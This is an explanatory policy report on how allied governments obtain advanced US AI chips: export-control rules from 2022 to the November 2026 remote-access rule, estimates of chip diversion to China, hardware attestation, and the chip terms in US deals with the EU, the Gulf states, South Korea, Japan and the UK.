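# Allied access to advanced computing hardware, and how hardware attestation would change the bargaining

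## What does an allied government need in order to have advanced compute?

Advanced compute means large numbers of specialised AI chips, and the servers, networks and electric power needed to train and run advanced AI on them. American companies design most of these chips, and the US government controls their export. Countries that have defence treaties with the United States, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and the members of NATO, depend on this supply and negotiate with Washington over it. So do the Gulf and Southeast Asian states that buy American chips, most of which are partners rather than treaty allies. Members of Congress have proposed the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to ensure that exporters can verify where a chip is after they sell it.

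### Why one chip is not enough

An AI chip is a processor designed to do very many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. Nvidia, the largest designer, accounts for about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022 at about $34,000, and analysts now measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", each being the amount of hardware that matches the computing power of one H100.

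Buyers want these chips by the thousand because a single chip would take far too long to complete a large training run. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, mention a training run of 10^26 operations, the size above which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government. One H100 would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years. A hundred thousand would need 10^6 seconds, a little under twelve days, if no chip ever had to wait for another. Real runs take longer because each chip works on a slice of the data or the model and must keep exchanging results with the rest, which involves waiting. The network between the chips therefore matters a great deal.

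O'Gara and colleagues give about 100,000 H100s as typical for a frontier developer. Those chips would cost $3.4 billion at the 2022 price and draw 100 megawatts before cooling, at around 1,000 watts each. Few governments would pay for that on their own, and many do not need to. Running a finished model for a country's hospitals or ministries takes far fewer chips than training a new one, and Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, thinks middle powers can afford the smaller facilities this requires even where frontier training is beyond them.

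### Where the chip comes from

Nvidia, an American company, designs its AI chips and sends the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. The most expensive component is high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and sits beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make most of it and ship it to TSMC, which joins the memory and processor in a single package.

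A server manufacturer then mounts the packaged chips on boards with ordinary processors and network equipment. No one country controls this step. Finally, the servers are installed in a data centre. The host country's government matters most at this stage, because it grants the permits and has a large say over the grid connection, without which the chips can't run.

A government does not automatically control the firms based in its country, such as ASML in the Netherlands or Samsung in South Korea. Liu and Turobov (*AI supply chain country report*, 2026) separate the activities of firms headquartered in a country from the activities that take place on its territory, and find that the two can differ widely. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four through its territory. Liu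 and Turobov point out that neither link gives a government control by itself. The government also needs a law, such as an export control, that binds the firm or the factory.

### Where the chips end up

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so went to all other countries, including treaty allies and Gulf buyers.

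Data on individual allies are poorer. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario exercise, assumes that Europe holds roughly 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025. In a May 2025 count of large clusters, Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France played only marginal roles, although all three are strong in traditional supercomputing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If Europe's 5% is about right, the whole continent has the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s. That would be enough for several frontier training runs at once if one company had them all in one place, but no company does.

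Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their holdings include data centres abroad, so American companies own some of the compute in allied countries.

### Owning, hosting and renting

An ally's government or a domestic firm can own chips at home, the ally can host a foreign company's data centre, or its users can rent chips abroad over a network (remote access). The speeds in this table are inferences from who holds the controls, not records of actual cut-offs.

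| Form of access | Who can cut it off | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chips under domestic ownership at home | The owner and the host government; the United States only by withholding new chips, parts, updates and servicing | Years, for chips already running |
| A foreign company's data centre on the ally's soil | The company, or its home government by an order to the company; the host government, through the power supply or the courts | Hours to days |
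| Remote access to chips abroad | The operator, its home government, and the government of the country where the chips stand | Minutes to hours |

An ally that owns chips on its own soil would lose advanced compute slowly, because the chips keep working after their maker stops deliveries. It would, however, lose access to the next generation. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. An embargo would therefore push an ally away from the frontier over a few years, but the ally could run older models for longer.

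Upkeep is the weak point in an allied government's access to advanced compute. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued guidance on buyers with Chinese parent companies. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) reports that legitimate data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice from BIS". The guidance did not concern allied governments, but the wording suggests that BIS regards the use and servicing of delivered chips as something it may restrict later.

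Domestically owned compute also rarely belongs to the state. Nvidia uses the phrase "sovereign AI" for projects that foreign governments support in their national interest, and these made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI notes that companies appear to own most of these projects.

Hosting a foreign company's data centre gives a government some leverage in a dispute, because its police and electricity regulator can reach the building. But the company keeps the administrator's passwords. A ministry that seized the machines could not be sure of being able to run them, while the company could close a customer's account from another continent. American ownership also exposes the data. Liu (2026) observes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that under the US CLOUD Act, the US government can reach data outside its territory if the servers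 belong to a US company.

Renting is the easiest form of access to start and to lose. Until recently, chip controls largely didn't cover it. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, complained in January 2025, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that a company that cannot import chips can "dial in remotely" to a data centre in Malaysia or elsewhere. In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule to close that route. The rule targets Chinese customers, and no ally loses access under it. But the US government now regulates who may use a chip over a network as well as who may receive one, and it could in principle apply the same kind of rule to other customers.

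### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Under the foreign direct product rule, American law may apply to a chip that goes from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian server hall without entering the United States. In the version for advanced computing, which appears in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, an item made abroad falls under US export regulations if it meets two tests. It meets the product test if it is a controlled kind of item and was made directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was itself made from that technology or software. It meets the destination test if it is going to a country the rule covers, or to a company headquartered in one. Nearly every advanced chip meets the product test, because almost all advanced chip factories depend on American tools and software.

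US rules classify chips as controlled based on their computing power, measured as total processing performance (TPP). TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in the calculation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main threshold as a TPP of 4,800. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also counts if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. Without that second threshold, a designer could sell several small, dense chips in place of one large one.

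An exporter needs government permission, called an export licence, to send a controlled chip to a listed destination. The licence can carry conditions on where the chip is used, by whom and for what. BIS decides each application under a published policy, which can matter as much as the licence requirement itself. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that enough of the chips remained available in the United States.

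The current list of destinations that require a licence dates from 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the country groups that already faced controls, which include China, Russia and several Gulf states. A German or Japanese buyer ordinarily needs no licence unless its ultimate parent company is Chinese. A data centre in Germany needs a licence if it provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies.

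For most allies, the controls currently concern who their buyers and customers are much more than how many chips they may have. Whether that remains true depends on Washington. Thailand is a longtime treaty ally, and the rule that put it on the list took effect three days after BIS filed it.

### Resale and diversion

A licence binds the people who apply for it, but chips can be resold. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explained that chip designers often do not sell directly to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and any of them can divert it, which means moving it after sale to a place or user that the licence does not allow.

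China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as consistent with smuggling. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government and corporate records to trace other routes, including purchases by universities.

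The amount of compute smuggled into China is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. Its researchers made one estimate from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from sales inside China. The two ranges overlap substantially, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on a guess at how much smuggling has gone undetected.

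### What changes if the seller can still check

BIS now uses intelligence, industry tips, trade data and customer visits to look for diverted chips, but none of these routinely shows where a particular chip is. The Chip Security Act would give BIS a routine way to find out.

An attestation is a statement of a chip's identity and the software it runs, signed with a secret key inside the chip. A remote server checks the signature, which no other chip could have produced if the key has stayed secret.

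Location verification is any method of establishing where a chip is after export. An inspector can check in person, or a trusted server can time the chip's signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server.

A party's outside option is what it has if it reaches no agreement, and a better one lets it demand more. An ally's outside option is whatever compute it could get without American consent, and Liu considers complete self-reliance unachievable. The American side has many other buyers, since AI companies want more chips than the industry can make.

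Ereli borrows from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman the idea that whoever is at the hub of a network can observe what passes through it and cut others off. Both powers weaken sharply once an ally takes delivery of chips that it owns and keeps at home. Attestation would restore much of the power to observe. It could also allow chips to be cut off, depending on the design, and O'Gara and colleagues discuss deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export controls. They also see a benefit for buyers, because a US government that was confident where chips were would have less reason to extend controls to the countries that smugglers pass through. An ally might then get more chips, or keep its access on easier terms, but have less control over them than it does now. It is unclear how that trade would work out and whether allies can shape it while the rules are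 still open.

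## What terms has the United States set for selling AI chips abroad?

The United States first restricted AI chip exports to keep them from China, and the early rules imposed few requirements on allies. On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted China's ability to obtain advanced chips and build supercomputers. The law firm Covington (2023) told clients that two further rules would update and expand these controls from 17 November 2023.

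The 2023 rules mattered more to other countries. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, they extended the controls beyond China and Macau to countries that BIS considered a security or diversion risk, including the Gulf states. Since November 2023 an exporter has also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Greenberg Traurig points out that this applies even if the company takes delivery elsewhere.

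### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world and sorted destinations into three tiers.

The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from these places could buy chips for use there in any number and without a licence. However, Hogan Lovells report that for certain transactions the buyer had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside the first tier, and renting them out over a network counted as a transfer. If an order exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first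 shipment.

The third tier was Macau and the countries under arms embargo, where BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial. All remaining countries were in the second tier, and each had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. That is half the number that O'Gara and colleagues give as typical for a single frontier developer. A second-tier government could double its cap by signing a technology security agreement with the United States. Small orders were exempt. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year without an individual licence, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*.

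Large data-centre companies could get around the national caps by becoming "validated end users", which BIS approved in advance instead of reviewing each shipment. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) describes two versions of this status. Companies from the United States and the 18 favoured places could apply for universal status, which let them build in many countries but limited how much of their computing power they could put outside the first tier. Companies from the second tier could apply only for national status, which covered one country at a time and came with TPP limits. Poland was in the second tier, so it was easier for an American cloud company than for a Polish one to build a large data centre in Warsaw, and the American company would have owned the chips there.

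Seventeen of the 27 EU members were in the second tier, including Poland, Portugal, Austria, Greece and the Baltic states. So were 19 of the 32 NATO members, which meant the United States was limiting chip sales to countries it had promised to defend. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. In a joint statement, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. They said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

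The EU had a practical complaint as well as a diplomatic one. It is a single market, so a French cloud company expects to serve customers in Poland on the same terms as customers in France. A French buyer that had signed the certificate might have had to treat its Polish customers as foreigners. It's hard to say how often this would have happened, because the rule never operated.

### The decision not to enforce it

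Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. In the announcement, quoted by the risk-research company Kharon, the administration objected that the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry, partners and allies. The protests may have contributed to the decision, but the new administration also wanted to sell more chips, and it is unclear how much influence allied governments had.

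BIS promised a replacement "in the future". On the same day, it warned that using certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend, risked breaking US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies in countries that were no longer subject to a cap on American chips could therefore face penalties for buying the main alternative.

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months because its repeal had only been announced in a press release. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies making "risk-based decisions" about which parts to follow. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement legally counted as a "rule". The GAO received the Commerce Department's answer on 30 January 2026. The confusion continued, and in May 2026 BIS had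 to issue guidance confirming that sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed a licence. According to Crowell & Moring (2026), the requirement still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule and BIS had suspended only the controls that depended on a chip's destination.

Meanwhile, the administration relaxed the terms for China. Pillsbury reports that President Trump announced in December 2025 that Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip if the US government received a 25% fee. The January 2026 rule that implemented this applied to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. This set an awkward precedent for allied governments because it suggested that even the restrictions on China, the reason for the whole system, could be negotiated for a price.

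### The draft of early 2026

The United States nearly issued the promised replacement in early 2026. In March, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that Commerce Department officials had drafted regulations requiring companies to get American permission for nearly all exports of AI chips. The draft did not exempt close allies, so even sales to Japan and Germany would have needed approval, and the conditions would have depended on the size of the order.

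Capital Brief, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, gave the draft's thresholds as numbers of GB300s, then Nvidia's latest chip. Exports of up to 1,000 chips would get a fairly simple review. Companies building larger clusters would need clearance in advance, and might have to disclose their business models or admit US government inspectors. If one company wanted more than 200,000 chips in a single country, the host government would have to take part. Washington would approve exports on that scale only to allies that made strict security commitments and matching investments in American AI. The draft did not specify a ratio for the matching investments.

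Reuters saw a document with a somewhat different scheme. Alper and Nellis report that foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would already need government-to-government assurances, and that installations of up to 200,000 could require visits by US export control officials. Freifeld (2026), also of Reuters, adds that for 200,000 or more, the planners considered requiring either investment in US data centres or security guarantees. The accounts agree that the largest projects would be handled between governments, but differ on the number of chips at which this would start, perhaps because the reporters saw different versions.

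According to Reuters, an exemption would have required the exporter, Nvidia or AMD, to monitor the chips after sale, and the recipient to run software that prevented them from being linked into a cluster. Earlier rules had relied mainly on the buyer's promises. This one would have used software to enforce them, which makes it relevant to attestation.

The draft went to other agencies for review on 26 February. On 13 March, about a week after the press reports, the Commerce Department withdrew it without giving a reason. "This supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft," a US official told Freifeld. The draft is not American policy, but one part of it would have extended an existing practice to more countries. Alper and Nellis note that Washington had already required Saudi Arabia to give government assurances before it could buy advanced chips.

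### The rule in force since November 2026

The current terms come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It came days after reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. The company denies this. The rule is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

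BIS said in its press release that the National Security Council and the Treasury ordered and wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. An ally that wants the terms changed may therefore get little from talking only to BIS, which issues the licences.

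The rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the three tiers, the worldwide licence requirement, several of the exceptions and the controls on AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. That rule still covers chips made abroad, so Washington already has the legal basis to impose a licence requirement on another country later.

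#### Licences for five more countries

The rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which it describes as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It also restores the older licence requirements for the countries covered in 2023.

An exclusion covers chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep filling its data centres in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one. The Diffusion Rule's provisions for validated end users also favoured American companies. Under both administrations, a country that Washington did not fully trust could host American-owned compute more easily than it could own any. This makes some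 sense for preventing diversion, since BIS can punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. It also leaves the host country with access that a foreign company can cut off in hours or days.

The Secretary of Commerce can add any other country to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could also face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Because import restrictions are not specific to chips, a government that is lax about its data centres could put its country's other exports to the United States at risk.

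None of the four Southeast Asian governments openly challenged the rule in its first days. Singapore's spokesperson defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*) and said it was discussing the details with US authorities. The country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said her government was prepared and would scrutinise data centres more closely, and Indonesia was consulting industry.

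Malaysia had the most to lose. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. Its government told operators to comply. The four governments made these public statements within days, and they may have asked for something quite different in private.

The rule also makes it harder for companies in the affected countries to design their own chips. Factories and packaging firms must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show that it isn't, and BIS has removed some of the ways to show this when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence.

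#### Data centres with Chinese customers

The other main part of the rule applies in every country, including the closest US allies. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS will review applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users, are exempt.

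The restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered. They apply to data centres "wherever located", so one in Oslo or Osaka can be covered. Some press accounts get this wrong. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), for instance, describes the restrictions as covering data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

BIS had to work around its own precedents to do this. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. The new rule mostly keeps that position and regulates the hardware instead. Before shipping, the exporter must consider who will use the chips. After delivery, if a data centre begins to serve such customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use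 as a transfer of the chips within the country, and the owner or operator needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator had no part in the original sale. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply.

Data centres that were already serving these customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot switch off chips it has already allowed to be exported, so it threatens the operator's supply of future chips. That threat is serious for a company that needs new chips every year or two, but much weaker for one that is content with the chips it has.

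The law firm Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable", and operators may challenge them in comments on the rule or in court.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the 12,000,000 TPP threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the 2022 price, they would cost around $26 million. Running continuously, they would take more than four years to complete the training run of 10^26 operations discussed earlier. The threshold is therefore far below what a frontier developer needs, though 760 chips can run a finished model for many users or train a smaller one.

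Earlier rules used the same unit, which allows a comparison.

| Computing power | In H100s | What the threshold does or would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP | about 760 | Triggers the licence requirement for data centres with customers from arms-embargoed countries or Macau (November 2026 rule) |
| 26.9 million TPP a year | about 1,700 | Set the most that one buyer could receive under the small-order exception (Diffusion Rule) |
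| 253 million TPP | about 16,000 | Required a first-tier buyer's certificate to reach BIS before shipment (Diffusion Rule) |
| 790 million TPP | about 50,000 | Capped a second-tier country's purchases for 2025–27 (Diffusion Rule) |

The threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, so as chips improve, fewer are needed to reach it. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 of them are enough. Operators can't easily avoid the threshold by spreading chips across sites, because data centres count as one if they are networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

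The rule may apply to chips in a Norwegian data centre. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal between Nscale, a British data-centre company, and a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The deal gave ByteDance the use of more than 2,000 B200s in Norway, and the subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Two thousand B200s total about 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. Norway and Britain are NATO members and were in the first tier of the Diffusion Rule. Whether Nscale now needs a licence may depend on how ByteDance uses the chips, because the rule exempts recommending videos but not training a general-purpose model.

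### What has changed for allies

The effect of these changes varies considerably by country. The table gives the terms for a company from each country buying a large number of chips for domestic use, assuming it has no Chinese parent or customers.

| Buyer's country | After the 2023 rules | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Draft of early 2026 (withdrawn) | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
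| Japan | No licence | No licence, no cap | US approval | No licence |
| Poland | No licence | Licence and national cap | US approval | No licence |
| Singapore | No licence | Licence and national cap | US approval | Licence |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence and national cap | US approval, with government assurances | Licence |

Japan's companies have been able to buy chips without a licence throughout, and the two proposals that would have changed the position of most allies never came into operation. A Japanese official could reasonably find this reassuring. But Japan's place in the first tier lasted only from January to May 2025, and ten months later the same government that had abolished the tiers was considering a licence requirement for everyone. No treaty guaranteed the favoured status, so one administration could grant it by regulation and the next could withdraw it with a press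 release. Poland did better from the change than Japan did, though neither had a vote on it. An ally planning a data centre that will take three years to build has little reason to assume that the terms when construction starts will still apply when the chips arrive.

The controls have also moved from the chip's destination towards its user. The November rule adds five destinations as well, but nearly all the restrictions that now bind treaty allies other than Thailand concern ownership and customers. These restrictions are more intrusive because they require continued checks. Customs officers can check a destination when the chips arrive, and little further checking is needed. A data centre can change its customers at any time, so the operator has to keep investigating who owns them, and BIS has to rely on the operator's records or find out some other way. Knowing where the chips are would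 not be enough, since the chips that ByteDance used in Norway were in the data centre where Nscale had installed them, and a location check would have found nothing wrong.

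## What have governments given in exchange for chips?

Since 2025, several governments have negotiated directly with Washington over AI chips, usually as part of a larger trade deal. They have offered to invest in the United States, buy American goods and adopt security rules modelled on American ones. Few have received a specific number of chips in return, and none of the main published texts obliges the United States to deliver any.

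### The European Union

The EU's terms are part of a wider trade deal that President Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, outlined in July 2025. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), issued on 21 August, is mostly about tariffs. It also states that the EU "intends to purchase at least $40 billion worth of US AI chips" and plans to adopt technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States". In return, Washington will "endeavour to facilitate such exports" once those requirements are in effect.

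So on chips, the EU has to act first, and the United States promises only to try. On tariffs, the United States "commits to apply" a rate of 15% to most European goods. The difference in wording has no legal effect because the framework is non-binding, according to GMF (2025), a transatlantic think tank. But it suggests that Washington wanted to promise little on chips.

The United States also gave up little by making its promise. In August 2025 a European buyer without a Chinese parent did not need a licence, because BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The promise was mainly useful as protection against new restrictions, and it protected buyers poorly. Six months later, Commerce Department officials circulated the draft that would have extended licensing requirements even to close allies.

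The Commission may have wanted the promise because the Diffusion Rule had put most EU members in the second tier. Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025) reports that access to chips was among the first issues Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, raised with American officials.

At the H100's 2022 price, $40 billion would buy about 1.2 million H100s, more than the roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents Europe has now. But nobody is responsible for buying them, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, observes that the framework has no binding mechanism to fund or allocate the purchases and does not guarantee supply. The framework also sets no deadline for the purchases, although the pledges on energy and investment run through 2028.

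The closest thing to a buyer is the EU's programme of "AI gigafactories", very large data centres with public funding. In July 2026 the Commission invited companies to bid for seven, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Broadband Breakfast's *EU Lays Out $11.4 Billion For 7 AI Gigafactories* reports that the Commission hopes to add $22.8 billion from private investors to the EU's $11.4 billion. The total of $34.2 billion would fall short of the $40 billion pledge even if all of it were spent on chips. Purchases by European cloud companies could make up the difference, but the statement doesn't specify whether they count, so either side could plausibly declare the target met or missed.

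The tariff part of the deal has gone further, with EU member states giving it their final approval on 25 June 2026, nine days before Trump's deadline (The Straits Times, *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline*, 2026). But in *All the trade promises the EU and the US never meant to keep*, Gijs, Munster and colleagues (2026) judged that many of the Turnberry commitments were "proving hard to keep" and that the pledge to buy $750 billion of American energy had never been realistic. In both the energy pledge and the chip pledge, the Commission promised purchases that others would have to make.

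### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states have needed US licences for advanced chips since 2023, which gave Washington much more to bargain with. In May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the United States and the UAE announced an "AI Acceleration Partnership" and a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati AI company G42 was to build. Five gigawatts is about fifty times the power that 100,000 H100s draw before cooling.

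Reuters reported preliminary terms under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would receive a fifth of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would receive the rest. The official announcements did not give these numbers, but they did list what the UAE would do in return. According to the White House, it would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, and would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with protections against diversion. The Commerce Department added that American companies would operate the data centres in Abu Dhabi. Two months earlier, the UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

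The chips came more slowly than the announcements. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that the deal had stalled, partly because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the Emirati investments settled first. American companies got licences before G42 did. Microsoft disclosed that it had received one in September for its own data centres in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about a third of the yearly share that Reuters had reported for the company. That authorisation doesn't show how many chips have arrived. The partnership was still going in June 2026, when Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg described close work with the UAE under it, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

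Saudi Arabia also pledged to invest in the United States, committing $600 billion in May 2025 and raising the figure to almost $1 trillion in November. Nvidia announced that Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, would buy several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Humain received the same authorisation as G42, for up to 35,000 GB300s, on the same day. The Commerce Department made both authorisations conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish.

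G42 had already made a large concession by April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, from its operations. Microsoft described the security terms as a binding agreement between the two companies, backed by assurances to both governments. In the Gulf model, a local company gives up Chinese suppliers, an American company takes a large role, and Washington considers licences. Much of that model was therefore in place before the Trump administration took office.

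### South Korea and Japan

South Korea obtained chips through ordinary purchases. On 31 October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 to Samsung, SK, Hyundai, Naver and the Korean government, which would receive up to 50,000 of them. Korean buyers did not need a licence, and Korean organisations would own and run the machines.

Two days earlier, Seoul and Washington had signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal", a memorandum on cooperation in AI, quantum computing and other fields. Japan had signed a similar one the day before that. Both memoranda are non-binding, and neither allocates any chips.

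South Korea also promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, and Japan promised $550 billion. The two governments made these promises mainly in exchange for lower tariffs, especially on cars, rather than for access to chips, which their companies could have bought anyway.

The same administration decides both tariffs and access to chips, so the two are less securely separated than they appear. The draft of early 2026 would have linked them for the largest projects by requiring matching investment. None of the five Korean buyers planned to buy enough chips to face that requirement, but under the version Reuters saw, they might still have needed assurances from their government.

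### The United Kingdom

In the British agreement, most of the money went from the United States to Britain. The two countries signed a Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, and American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it. Nvidia planned to install up to 120,000 chips there with partners including Nscale, which later rented chips in Norway to ByteDance.

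The British memorandum is also non-binding, and it takes effect only alongside progress on a separate trade agreement. In December 2025 the United States suspended the technology deal, which press reports attributed to disagreements over British food standards and the UK's tax on digital services. The suspension shows that Washington was willing to hold up technology cooperation with one of its closest allies over disputes unrelated to chip security. British companies could still buy chips, because they had never needed the memorandum to do so, and Britain still joined an American-led group that same month.

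### Pax Silica

That group was Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Taiwan, the EU and Canada attended the launch on 12 December 2025 as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. By August 2026, Pax Silica had 25 signatories by ITIF's count, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI. Jeffrey Bean of ORF America, a think tank, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The two counts may treat the EU and Taiwan differently.

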